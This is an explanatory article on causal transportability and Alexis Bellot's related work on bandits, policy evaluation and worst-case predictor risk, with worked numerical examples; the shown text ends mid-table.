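# Alexis Bellot's research on transportability: when causal knowledge carries over to new environments

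## Transportability theory and Bellot's starting point, 2011 to 2022

Transportability theory is the part of causal inference concerned with applying conclusions from one environment in another. An environment is any setting that generates data, such as a hospital or a simulator. The source environment supplies the data, and the target environment is where the conclusion is to be used. The theory gives conditions under which this transfer is sound even though some causal mechanisms differ between the two. Alexis Bellot, a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London, has applied it to learning by trial and error, to prediction and to the behaviour of AI agents. He came to the subject from medical statistics. According to *CV Alexis Bellot* (2023), he did his doctorate at Cambridge from 2017 to 2021 under Mihaela van der Schaar, with a thesis titled *Hypothesis testing and causal inference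 with heterogeneous medical data*. From June 2021 to May 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia with Elias Bareinboim, one of the theory's two founders, before joining DeepMind.

### Mechanisms, and where they may differ

The theory describes each environment by a structural causal model (SCM). An SCM has a function for every observed variable $V$,

$$V \leftarrow f_V(\mathrm{Pa}_V, U_V),$$

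where $\mathrm{Pa}_V$ are the observed direct causes of $V$ and $U_V$ is unobserved noise, together with a probability distribution over all the noise. The function that sets a variable and the distribution of the noise it uses make up that variable's mechanism.

A small example from Bellot, Malek and Chiappa (2023), in *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments*, is enough to show all the definitions at work. Physicians have historical records and want to plan a clinical trial of a hypertension treatment against Alzheimer's disease. Every variable is 0 or 1. $X$ is the dose, $W$ is blood pressure, $Z$ is age (1 for older patients), and $Y$ is a biomarker of the disease, scored so that higher is better. $U$ stands for things nobody recorded, such as diet and exercise, and takes each of its two values half the time. The equations are

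$$X \leftarrow U, \qquad W \leftarrow X, \qquad Y \leftarrow Z \oplus (W \cdot U),$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", equal to 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1. They are not meant as medicine. Their merit is that one can work out every quantity by hand.

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it, so here arrows run from $X$ to $W$ and from both $W$ and $Z$ to $Y$. (Bellot and his co-authors also allow an arrow from age to dose, which these equations don't use.) A dashed two-headed arc joins $X$ and $Y$ because both of their functions use $U$, an unmeasured common cause, or unobserved confounder.

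An intervention, written $do(x)$, sets $X$ to the value $x$, replacing the function that normally determines it. Because of the confounder, this differs from looking up patients who happened to get dose $x$. Under $do(X=1)$, blood pressure becomes 1 and $Y = Z \oplus U$, which averages 0.5 because $U$ is a fair coin. But the patients who received dose 1 without intervention all have $U=1$. For them $Y = 1 - Z$, which averages 0.4 if 60% of the patients in the records are older. A physician who treats the records as an experiment therefore gets the effect of the high dose wrong, no matter how many patients the records contain.

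To compare two environments, one draws a selection diagram, which is the causal diagram with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. In the example, the trial will recruit younger patients than those in the records, so the only selection node points to $Z$.

The absent selection nodes convey most of the information in such a diagram. Omitting a selection node that points to $Y$ means assuming that the function $f_Y$ and the distribution of its noise are the same in both environments. Source data alone cannot establish this assumption, and it cannot be tested before there is data from the target, so it has to come from knowledge of the subject. Including an unnecessary node throws away some information, but wrongly omitting one is worse because it can produce a confident and false answer.

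### The transport formula

This example assumes that the source effects are known for each age group, perhaps from an earlier randomised trial. Under $do(X=0)$ blood pressure is 0 and $Y = Z$, so the biomarker is 0 for every younger patient and 1 for every older one. Under $do(X=1)$ the biomarker averages 0.5 in both groups. Older patients make up 60% of the source population and 40% of the target population.

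| | Younger ($Z=0$) | Older ($Z=1$) | Source average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $do(X=0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $do(X=1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The low dose is better in the source, but the high dose is better in the target. More historical data would not help a physician who copied the source's best policy, because the source averages are already exact.

The remedy is to reweight. Write $P$ for probabilities in the source and $P^*$ for those in the target. Splitting the target effect by age gives

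$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)).$$

The dose does not change anybody's age, so the last factor is simply $P^*(z)$. And since no selection node points to $W$ or $Y$, a patient of a given age responds to a given dose in the same way in both environments, which lets the source's age-specific effect stand in for the target's:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

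For the low dose this comes to $0 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, and for the high dose to $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. Both results are correct, and they required no experiment in the target, only its age distribution.

Suppose, in the same example, that blood pressure in the trial population responds to the dose in the opposite direction, $W \leftarrow 1 - X$, but the diagram has no selection node on $W$. The true target values are then 0.5 for the low dose and 0.4 for the high one. Without that node, the formula still returns 0.4 for the low dose and 0.5 for the high one, so anyone relying on it would choose the worse dose and could not detect the mistake from the source data.

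### Deciding whether a quantity is transportable

Demographers have used reweighting by age for about a century under the name "standardization", as Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) point out in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*. There was no way to tell when it was valid until *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) supplied one and introduced selection diagrams to express it.

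Their running example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles and considered for New York, where the measured variable $Z$ has a different distribution. If $Z$ is age, the formula above applies. But suppose age is unmeasured and $Z$ is language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on treatment or outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles effect holds unchanged in New York, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If the difference in skill reflects a real difference in age, the unadjusted effect may be wrong. The choice of formula therefore depends on which mechanism produced the difference, which can't be determined by statistical comparison because the data on skill, treatment and outcome could look the same in all of these cases.

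Their graphical test for the age formula starts by deleting the arrows into $X$, since an intervention overrides them. If a set of measured variables, none of them affected by the treatment, then blocks every path from the selection nodes to the outcome, it is correct to average the source effects over that set's target distribution. Age meets this condition in the hypertension example because the only path from the selection node to the biomarker runs through it. A selection node that points only at the treatment does not stop experimental results from carrying over, since randomising the treatment removes any differences in how people came to receive it. Other diagrams require other formulas. In their example where $Z$ lies on the path from treatment to outcome, and the two environments differ only in how strongly $Z$ responds to the treatment, the right weights are $P^*(z \mid x)$ rather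 than $P^*(z)$.

A target quantity is transportable if the available data and the selection diagram determine it uniquely. In this early work, the available data are observations and experiments from the source plus observations from the target. To show that a quantity is *not* transportable, it is enough to find two models that fit the diagram and agree on the available data but disagree on the quantity. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, did this for the smallest possible case, in which $X$ causes $Y$, an unobserved confounder affects both, and a selection node points to $Y$. Let $U$ be a fair coin and $X \leftarrow U$ in both models. Let $S$ be 0 in the source and 1 in the target. One model has $Y \leftarrow (X \oplus U) \oplus S$ and the other has $Y \leftarrow S \lor (X \oplus U)$, where $\lor$ means "or". In the source, both reduce to $Y = X \oplus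 U$, so every observation and experiment gives the same results. In the target, $X$ always equals $U$ without intervention, and both models give $Y = 1$ for everyone. Under $do(X=1)$ in the target, half the population has $U = 0$, and those people get $Y = 0$ in the first model and $Y = 1$ in the second. The probability that $Y = 1$ is therefore 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second, and no amount of the available kinds of data can determine which is correct.

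The 2011 paper also had a recursive procedure for harder diagrams, but it missed some transportable effects. The 2012 paper replaced it with a complete algorithm, which breaks the effect into factors, one for each cluster of variables connected by unobserved confounders, and looks for each factor first in the source experiments and then in the target observations. If it finds a factor in neither, it stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that two rival models like those above exist whenever this happens, so no formula exists. *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* (Bareinboim, Lee and colleagues, 2013) extended the theory to several source environments with only some experiments available in each. Bareinboim and Pearl proved completeness for that setting in a sequel of the same name.

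These are strong results, but the algorithm's verdict is guaranteed to be right only if the selection diagram is correct, which the algorithm cannot check. The results also concern exact distributions, so an estimate from a finite sample can still be off even when the formula is right.

### What remains when there is no unique answer

A "not transportable" result rarely means that the data are useless. The simplest illustration is the "bow" diagram, in which $X$ causes $Y$ and an unobserved confounder affects both. Bellot, Malek and Chiappa consider it with a selection node on $X$ and only observational data from the source. The mechanism of $Y$ and the distribution of the confounder are then the same in both environments. Since $do(x)$ overrides the mechanism of $X$, the effect of $do(x)$ is also the same in the source and the target, but observational data do not determine it.

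They do confine it. Let $Y_x$ be the value that $Y$ would take under $do(x)$, and split the population by the $X$ each person actually had:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(Y_x = y,\ X = x) + P(Y_x = y,\ X \neq x).$$

For people who had $X = x$ already, the intervention changes nothing, so the first term is just the observed $P(x, y)$. About the others the data are silent. Perhaps none of them would have had outcome $y$ under $x$, perhaps all of them would. The second term therefore lies anywhere between 0 and $1 - P(x)$, which gives

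$$P(x,y) \;\le\; P^*(y \mid do(x)) \;\le\; P(x,y) + 1 - P(x).$$

Suppose half the patients in the records took a drug, and 30% of all patients both took it and recovered. The probability of recovery if everyone takes the drug is then between 0.3 and $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. The width of the interval, 0.5, is the share of patients who did not take the drug. If another 10% of all patients recovered without it, then by the same reasoning the probability of recovery if no one takes it is between 0.1 and 0.6.

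The two intervals overlap, as they always do in the binary bow, whatever the data. So observational bounds of this kind cannot identify the better treatment by themselves. They can only rule out some values for each treatment, which still helps a learner that would otherwise start with no information.

The same algebra explains the two rival models of the previous section. In the target's observations there, half the people have $X = 1$ and everybody has $Y = 1$, so the algebra gives an interval from 0.5 to 1, with one model at each end.

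### Canonical models

A few lines of algebra are enough for the bow, but larger diagrams require a systematic way to search over every SCM that fits the data. This is difficult because the noise could be anything from a single coin flip to a thousand continuous variables with any joint distribution. Canonical models remove this difficulty when the observed variables are discrete.

The idea goes back to Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994, posted online in 2013). Once the noise is fixed, $Y$ is a function of $X$ alone. When both variables are binary, there are only four such functions, called response types. $Y$ can always be 0, equal $X$, be the opposite of $X$, or always be 1. $X$ has no observed causes in the bow, so it has just two types, 0 and 1. A canonical model of the bow therefore consists of eight probabilities that sum to 1, one for each pair of types. The confounder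 appears as dependence between the type of $X$ and the type of $Y$.

Here are two canonical models for the drug example, where $Y = 1$ means recovery. They differ only among the patients who did not take the drug.

| Response type of $Y$ | Took the drug (both models) | Did not take it, model A | Did not take it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
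| Recovers only without it | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always recovers | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both models reproduce the records exactly. For instance, in each model, among those who did not take the drug, 0.1 recovered and 0.4 did not. The effect of giving everyone the drug is the sum of the rows "recovers only with the drug" and "always recovers". This is 0.3 in model A and 0.8 in model B, the two ends of the interval. Since the records and the effect are both sums of cells, a computer can easily find the ends by linear programming.

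Extra knowledge further constrains the cells. If a physician is sure that the drug never prevents a recovery, the row "recovers only without it" must be zero. The 10% who recovered without the drug must then be people who always recover. The interval shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.8 for giving everyone the drug, and to between 0.1 and 0.4 for banning it.

Searching only the eight cells gives the same interval as searching every SCM for the bow. However complicated an SCM's noise is, each noise value fixes which $X$ the person gets and how $Y$ would respond to either $X$, so it belongs to exactly one cell. Adding up the probability of the noise values in each cell gives a canonical model with the same observations and effects as the original, because these depend on the noise only through the cell. Conversely, every set of eight probabilities is itself a legitimate SCM, so the search includes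 no effects that an SCM could not produce.

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2022), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved the general version. For any causal diagram with discrete observed variables, SCMs with that diagram and finitely many noise values can generate every counterfactual distribution that any SCM with that diagram can. Bounding counterfactual probabilities then becomes a polynomial optimisation problem. The polynomials appear because larger diagrams have several independent noise variables, whose probabilities multiply.

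This approach can require many noise values. For the hypertension diagram, with all variables binary, Bellot and colleagues need 2 for age, 4 for blood pressure and 32 for the confounder of dose and biomarker. Every further cause of a variable multiplies such numbers. An optimiser may also settle on a local optimum and return an interval that is too narrow, a danger Balke and Pearl had already noticed in non-linear problems. The argument also depends on the observed variables being discrete. With continuous variables there is no finite list of response types, so one has to choose a parametric family for the noise, and no data can justify that choice.

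Selection diagrams fit into this scheme with little extra work. Each environment gets its own canonical model, and wherever a selection node is absent, the corresponding parameters must be equal in the source and target. Source data then constrain the target through these shared parameters. Bellot's later methods use this in two ways. One is Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws the target's parameters at random from those the data still allow and acts on the draw. The other searches the compatible target environments for the one in which a given predictor has its highest expected error, called its worst-case risk.

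## Choosing actions with data from other environments, 2023 to 2024

A physician running a trial learns which treatment is better from how patients respond, but some patients receive the worse treatment along the way. The multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model of this problem. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one action from a fixed list and sees only that action's reward. Its regret is the total reward it lost by not taking the best action in every round. If one drug helps 60% of patients and another helps 50%, each use of the weaker drug adds 0.1 to the expected regret.

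Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps regret low by randomising. The learner maintains a probability distribution over the actions' expected rewards. Each round it draws one set of expected rewards from that distribution, takes the action with the highest reward in the draw, and updates the distribution using the result. It therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best, so it experiments less as it becomes more certain.

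In their 2023 paper, Bellot and colleagues let such a learner start with batches of data from one or more source environments and a selection diagram for each source. The learner then acts in a target environment. The diagrams don't specify the functions, the noise or the size of any difference between environments. Earlier transfer methods for bandits mostly assumed that the environments resembled each other in some fixed way, or had the learner experiment in all of them.

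### Why not just copy the records?

Copying data from another environment can be worse than starting with no data. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a two-action example in which the action is $X \leftarrow U_1$ and the reward is $Y \leftarrow X \oplus U_1 \oplus U_2$. The noise variables are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.9. In the records, $X$ always equals $U_1$, so the two cancel and both actions appear to have an average reward of 0.9. When the learner sets $X$ itself, they no longer cancel, and the average reward is 0.82 for action 1 and only 0.18 for action 0. In simulation, a Thompson sampler that treated 500 such records as its own experience did far worse than one with no records.

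The records can still be used to bound each action's expected outcome. In the bow diagram, where an unobserved confounder affects both action and outcome, the bounds are 0.09 to 0.99 for action 0 and 0.81 to 0.91 for action 1. Zhang and Bareinboim give such intervals to a learner that discards any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit and never estimates an action's value above its upper limit.

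They solved three set-ups. In the bow, the intervals can speed up learning but never eliminate an action outright. In the second, the records come from experiments on a variable $Z$ that influences $X$, and the learner controls $X$. The intervals can then sometimes eliminate an action before the first round. In the third, the learner controls $Z$ and the records come from experiments on $X$. Both actions get the same interval, so the records don't help. Each set-up needed its own derivation, and Bellot and colleagues wanted a method for any diagram and any set of marked differences.

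### Thompson sampling with transportability

Their algorithm, Thompson sampling with transportability (tTS), describes the target environment with a canonical model, in which the noise takes finitely many values. The unknowns are the response tables, which give each variable's value for every combination of its observed causes and its noise, and the probability of each noise value.

Before any data arrive, each table entry is equally likely to be any of the variable's possible values. The noise probabilities have a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over lists of probabilities. If noise value $j$ starts with weight $\alpha_j$ and then occurs $n_j$ times, its updated weight is $\alpha_j + n_j$.

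The selection diagram determines which records can update each part of the model. In the hypertension example, only age has a selection node, so the historical records can update the tables for blood pressure and the biomarker, as well as the distribution of the unobserved confounder. Only trial patients can update the distribution of age. The trial provides no information about how doctors normally choose a dose, because the learner sets the dose in the trial.

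Counting would be easy if anyone could see the noise. Since nobody can, tTS uses Gibbs sampling, which fills in one group of unknowns at a time, given the current values of the others:

1. For every record, draw noise values from those that reproduce the record under the current tables, in proportion to their current probabilities.
2. Go through the tables. If a record with its newly drawn noise relies on an entry, that record fixes the entry. Draw the remaining entries uniformly at random.
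3. Count the records with each noise value, add the counts to the Dirichlet weights, and draw new probabilities.

Steps 2 and 3 use a source record only where its environment shares the relevant mechanism or noise distribution with the target. Repeating the steps many times yields draws from the posterior, the distribution over models given all the data. tTS takes one draw, computes each action's expected reward in the target under that model, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It then adds the new record to the data and resumes the sampler where it stopped.

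The regret guarantee assumes exact draws, but the sampler may move slowly when there are many records, because an entry in step 2 cannot change while any record still relies on it. When source data confine a reward to an interval, more source data won't show where in the interval it lies. The learner's initial beliefs within the interval therefore come from the priors, and only experiments in the target can correct them.

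### The regret bound

Let $\bar v$ be the source data, $\tilde X$ the action that is truly best in the target, and $H$ the entropy of the learner's beliefs about $\tilde X$. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the learner is sure which action is best and $\ln K$ when all $K$ actions are equally likely to be. Bellot and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T \mid \bar v] \;\le\; \Gamma \sqrt{H(\tilde X \mid \bar v)\, T}.$$

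In the proof, $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the ratio of a round's expected regret to the square root of the information the round yields about which action is best. A learner with a finite $\Gamma$ can therefore choose actions with high expected regret only when they are informative. The total information from all rounds cannot exceed the entropy $H$, which measures the initial uncertainty about the best action. For a fixed total, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round yields the same amount, $H/T$. The total regret is therefore at most $T \cdot \Gamma\sqrt{H/T}$, which is the bound.

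The argument comes from Russo and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), which proved it without source data. When rewards span at most 1 and one action reveals nothing about another, their result corresponds to $\Gamma = \sqrt{K/2}$. Bellot and colleagues give a limit of $K/2$ in a footnote, but that limit applies to Russo and Van Roy's ratio, which squares the regret. The bound above has $\Gamma$ outside the root, so it should use the square root of that limit. With two or more actions, the footnote's version is still true but looser.

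For five actions, $\Gamma = \sqrt{5/2} \approx 1.58$. With no prior knowledge, $H = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and the bound over 1,000 rounds is $1.58 \times \sqrt{1610} \approx 63$. If the source data reduce $H$ to 0.2, the bound falls to about 22. However, an entropy of 0.2 requires strong prior knowledge, such as a probability of about 96.5% on one action with the rest split evenly among the others. With the footnote's limit, the two bounds would be about 100 and 35.

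$\Gamma$ can also shrink. Suppose age is measured and affects both dose and outcome, and each age group's response to each dose is already known from the source. The learner then only has to learn the target's age distribution, and it can do so from any dose. Bellot and colleagues show that half the number of age groups can then replace $K/2$. With five doses and two age groups, the bound for a learner that has no idea which dose is best drops from 63 to 40.

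Entropy can make the source data look less useful than they are. Suppose the data show that two treatments both succeed between 50% and 52% of the time. The learner may have no idea which is better, so $H$ is at its maximum, but choosing the worse one lowers the probability of success by at most 0.02 per round. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) makes a related point for large problems, where a "blurry" idea of the true parameters is enough for low regret and takes much less information to acquire. For such cases, Bellot and colleagues offer a second bound that replaces $H$ with the information the coming rounds would yield about the model's parameters.

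Both bounds apply to regret averaged over the target environments that the learner considers possible. They barely constrain regret in a target to which the learner's priors give almost no weight, and they do not constrain it at all in a target that its diagram excludes.

### Three simulations

Bellot and colleagues tested tTS on three simulated problems, averaging regret over ten runs. They compared it with plain Thompson sampling and with UCB, which takes the action with the highest reward still plausible given the data. Neither used the source data.

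The simplest problem has two actions and one measured context variable whose distribution differs between source and target. From 1,000 source records, tTS placed the better action's expected reward between 0.3 and 0.9 and the other's between 0.1 and 0.8. Although these ranges overlap heavily, tTS identified the better action after about 80 rounds, compared with about 300 without the records, and chose it 99% of the time instead of 93%. The records also provided information about how outcomes depend on the context, so tTS learned more from each new round.

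The gap was larger in the hypertension problem, which now had five doses. tTS chose the best dose in 67% of rounds, plain Thompson sampling in 35% and UCB in 28%. The paper lists random choice at 17%, although five doses imply 20%. In a side experiment, Bellot and colleagues replaced the source data with artificial priors of varying width, all centred on the true values. Regret rose with entropy, as the bound suggests.

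In the last problem, a website chooses among six adverts and has 500 records from another site whose visitors have a different age distribution. Unobserved factors link users' preferences to both the adverts they saw and their clicks. tTS again had clearly lower regret than the other methods.

These results show that source data can speed up learning, but they are weaker evidence that tTS avoids being misled by it. According to the equations in the paper's appendix, the best action is the same in source and target in all three problems, so none reproduces the reversal that motivates the paper. Bellot and colleagues also did not include a learner that copies the source data naively, which would have shown how much the selection diagram contributes.

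In the hypertension problem, the diagram marks age as the mechanism that may differ between environments, but the equations in the appendix keep the age mechanism the same and change the blood-pressure mechanism. The appendix may contain an error. If it describes the experiment as run, tTS succeeded with a diagram that lacked a necessary selection node. That wouldn't show that tTS is robust to such an omission, because the highest dose is best in both environments, so the wrong assumption still leads to the right action.

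### When the diagram is wrong

Whether the guarantee tolerates an error in the diagram depends only on whether the error adds something or leaves something out. Any number of extra arrows, confounders and selection nodes is safe, because they enlarge the set of models the learner considers and the true model remains in it. If there were no confounding in the drug example used for the bow, the drug's recovery rate would be exactly $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Someone who adds a confounder to be safe gets the wide interval instead, which is less informative but still contains 0.6.

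Bellot and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of caution in a simulation where the source and target were identical. The learner assumed that the share of people with $Z=1$ in the target could be anything, or lay between 0.2 and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.4 and 0.6. Wider ranges led to higher regret. They add that tTS with such over-cautious diagrams never does worse than methods without source data, but the propositions show only that its upper bound on expected regret is no higher.

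If the diagram omits a necessary arrow or selection node, the learner may exclude the true rewards from the start, and Bellot and colleagues expect it to do worse than one that ignores the source data. They do not estimate how much worse it would do, which depends on the diagram and the functions. The way tTS pools data suggests that recovery could be slow. When it wrongly treats a mechanism as shared, it adds source and target records together, so 1,000 misleading source records would outweigh several hundred contrary observations from the target.

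Counting selection nodes is a poor way to judge whether source data will help. In the bow graph, the interval can be wide even when the two environments are identical, and differences in mechanisms that don't affect the reward don't make the source data less useful. The running time of tTS grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions and the number of records.

### Hidden contexts and larger action sets

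tTS assumes that source and target record the same variables. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, drop this assumption. Their example is a car that chooses a driving policy for the weather. The source data include the true weather $Z$, but in the target the car sees only a proxy $W$, such as a camera image. The frequency of each kind of weather changes between environments, while the way weather produces images and rewards does not. The correct formula is

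$$P^*(y \mid w, do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid z, x)\, P^*(z \mid w).$$

In an example with invented numbers, a sensor reads "wet" on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones in both environments. It rains on half of all days in the source. In the target, the sensor reads "wet" on 34% of days, so the share of rainy days $r$ satisfies $0.9r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.34$, which gives $r = 0.2$. After a wet reading, the probability of rain is 82% in the source but only 53% in the target. Cautious driving always earns 0.6, while fast driving earns 0.9 when it is dry and 0.4 in rain. On a wet reading, fast driving earns an average of 0.49 in the source and 0.64 in the target. A car that copied the source's rule would drive cautiously on every wet reading in the target and lose about 0.04 each time on average.

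Such losses never stop accumulating. In the simulations of Deng and colleagues, regret grew linearly for learners that copied the source's rule but levelled off for learners that started from nothing. The 2023 experiments lacked this comparison. Learners guided by the formula avoided the harm and learned faster than those without source data. When the proxy is an image, the sum above becomes hard to solve, so Deng and colleagues train a neural network to infer the hidden context. Their method still requires a source where somebody recorded that context.

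Another restriction of tTS is that each action sets a single variable. In practice, a doctor may be able to prescribe two drugs, either one, or neither. The number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of variables. With three binary variables, each of which the learner can set to 0, set to 1 or leave alone, there are 27 actions. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, extend the problem to actions that can set several variables at once.

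Their learner uses the causal diagram to drop sets of variables that could never be the best ones to control. It can also use knowledge about actions that are impossible in the target. For instance, nobody can set a patient's blood pressure directly, but if a drug affects the disease only through blood pressure, an estimate of what direct control could achieve gives an upper limit on what the drug can achieve. Like Bellot and colleagues, they prove a regret bound that tightens as the prior data become more informative. Their learner is a version of UCB that uses limits on the rewards, so it needs no prior over causal models.

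### Evaluating a policy before using it

A bandit has to try actions in the target, but sometimes we want to know how well a given policy would do there before anyone uses it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the patient and may be random. In the hypertension example, a policy that gives the high dose to younger patients and the low dose to older ones yields $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$ in the target, while the best single dose for everyone yields 0.5.

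Jung and Bellot (2024), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation Across Multiple Different Experimental Datasets*, estimate a policy's value from several experiments at sites that may differ from the target. They provide graphical criteria for when the available experiments determine that value, and estimators for computing it from finite samples. Jung, Tian and Bareinboim had earlier combined experiments to estimate the effect of several treatments given together, in *Estimating Joint Treatment Effects by Combining Multiple Experiments*.

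The main estimator is a form of double machine learning. In the simplest case, with one source experiment, it uses two fitted models. One predicts the outcome from the patient's characteristics and treatment, and the other reweights the source patients to match the target population and the policy under evaluation. The estimator averages the predictions over the target population, then corrects that average using the reweighted prediction errors from the source. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if both are off by about 10%, the estimate is off by something like 1%. The estimator can therefore converge fast even when flexible machine-learning models converge slowly. If both models' errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ records, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for a simple average.

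That guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how many records are enough. In tests on synthetic data, the estimator converged faster than methods that used only the outcome model or only the weights, especially when the fitted models were noisy. It also tended to converge faster on data from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments, and Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment on class sizes, but it did not beat the simpler methods in every case.

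## Bounding a predictor's error in an unseen environment, 2022 to 2024

Jung and Bellot's estimators work only when the available experiments determine a policy's value. Often the data are consistent with a range of values, and the same is true of a predictor's error in a new environment. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic model may want to know how often the model will be wrong about the hospital's own patients, when all the data come from elsewhere. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how to calculate the highest error consistent with the data and the selection diagram.

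Kasra Jalaldoust, of Bareinboim's laboratory at Columbia, and Bellot contributed equally to the paper. They built on the 2022 theorem of Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim that canonical models can stand in for all SCMs over discrete variables. The first version of the technical report dates from May 2023, according to its cover, and the finished paper appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

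Domain generalization is the task of learning a predictor from one or more source environments for a target that supplies no data. Let $h$ be a predictor that guesses a label $Y$ from inputs $X$, and let $L$ be the loss for each guess. The predictor's risk is its expected loss. If a wrong guess costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the risk is just the share of wrong guesses. The worst-case risk is

$$\overline{R}(h) = \max_{\text{compatible } P^*} \mathbb{E}_{P^*}[L(Y, h(X))].$$

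A target distribution $P^*$ is compatible if some set of SCMs, one for each environment, generates both $P^*$ and the source data and has the same unmarked mechanisms in every environment. For example, suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and only the age distribution can change. If the target's age distribution is unknown, the model's risk in the target could be anything from 5% to 30%, so the worst-case risk is 30%.

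### Low source error and direct causes can both mislead

Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example in which two rules for choosing a predictor both pick the wrong one. The first rule is to choose the predictor with the lowest error in the source environments. The second, which is more cautious and common in causal work on prediction, is to use only the direct causes of the label, because their relation to the label stays the same when other mechanisms change.

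Ten binary variables $C_1, \dots, C_{10}$ are the observed causes of $Y$. Their parity is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. An unobserved confounder $U$, which equals 1 in 20% of cases, affects both $Y$ and another variable $W$:

$$Y \leftarrow U \oplus \text{parity}(C), \qquad W \leftarrow U \oplus U_W.$$

A last variable, $Z$, copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The environments differ in how often the causes equal 1 and in how noisy $W$ is. The noise $U_W$ equals 1 in 1% of cases in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target. The paper lists these errors:

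| Predictor | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{parity}(C) \oplus W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| $\text{parity}(C)$ | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The equations give exact target errors of 50% for the predictor that combines $W$ with the parity, 20% for the parity alone and 5% for $Z$. In the sources, $W$ almost reveals the confounder, so the combined predictor is nearly perfect. In the target, $W$ is pure noise, so the same predictor is no better than a coin flip. The parity alone is stable but misses the confounder in every environment. $Z$ does best in the target even though it is an effect of $Y$, not a cause. It can be wrong only when it has copied $W$, which happens 10% of the time, so its risk can't exceed 10% as long as the mechanism of $Z$ stays the same.

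Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, had already disputed that causal features are always the ones to keep. They studied when the source data uniquely determine how a summary of the inputs relates to the label in the target. The source data don't determine this for $Z$, because the probability of $Y$ given $Z$ depends on what happens to $W$. In their slides, Jalaldoust and colleagues give this as a reason to bound the risk directly, since a predictor can be reliable even when that probability varies.

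A simulated medical example in the 2024 paper shows the same pattern. A hospital wants to predict Alzheimer's disease, and only the mechanism that determines blood pressure may differ from the source environment. In the worst case, predictors that used blood pressure did about as well as chance, while one that used a symptom of the disease did better.

### Searching for the worst environment

The paper's first theorem turns the definition of worst-case risk into an optimisation problem over discrete variables:

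1. Give every environment, including the target, its own canonical model.
2. Require each source's model to reproduce that source's data.
3. Wherever a selection node is absent, require the variable's response types to have the same distribution in the two environments.
4. Among the models that remain, find the target with the highest risk.

The resulting upper bound is tight, meaning no lower one would be valid. As in the earlier drug example, searching the canonical models gives the same answer as searching every compatible SCM.

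The third requirement needs a small correction because, as printed, it matches the distribution of each variable's response types separately. If a source and the target share the mechanisms of two confounded variables, the joint distribution of their response types must match too. Otherwise the search includes targets that the diagram excludes, and the upper bound on the error is still valid but may be too high.

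The paper's bow example is small enough to solve by hand, and the repair makes no difference there. Both sources have $X \leftarrow U_X \oplus U$. The label is $Y \leftarrow (X \oplus U) \oplus U_Y$ in source 1 and $Y \leftarrow (X \oplus U) \lor U_Y$ in source 2. In both sources, the confounder $U$ equals 1 in 95% of cases and $U_Y$ equals 1 in 5%, while $U_X$ equals 1 in 20% of cases in source 1 and 90% in source 2. The target shares the mechanism of $Y$ with source 1 and the mechanism of $X$ with source 2. The predictor guesses "not $X$", which is wrong in 9.5% of cases in source 1 and about 5.5% in source 2.

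Source 2 fixes the share of the target with $X = 1$ at $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.14$. Source 1 restricts the response types of $Y$. One mixture that reproduces its data exactly has $Y$ always 0 for 0.7225 of the population, always 1 for 0.1825, and equal to $X$ for 0.095. But neither source shows which response types go with which value of $X$ in the target, because no source has both of the target's mechanisms. The worst target pairs them like this:

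| Response type of $Y$ | Share of target | $X$ | $Y$ | Guess "not $X$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.7225 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Equals $X$ | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Always 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
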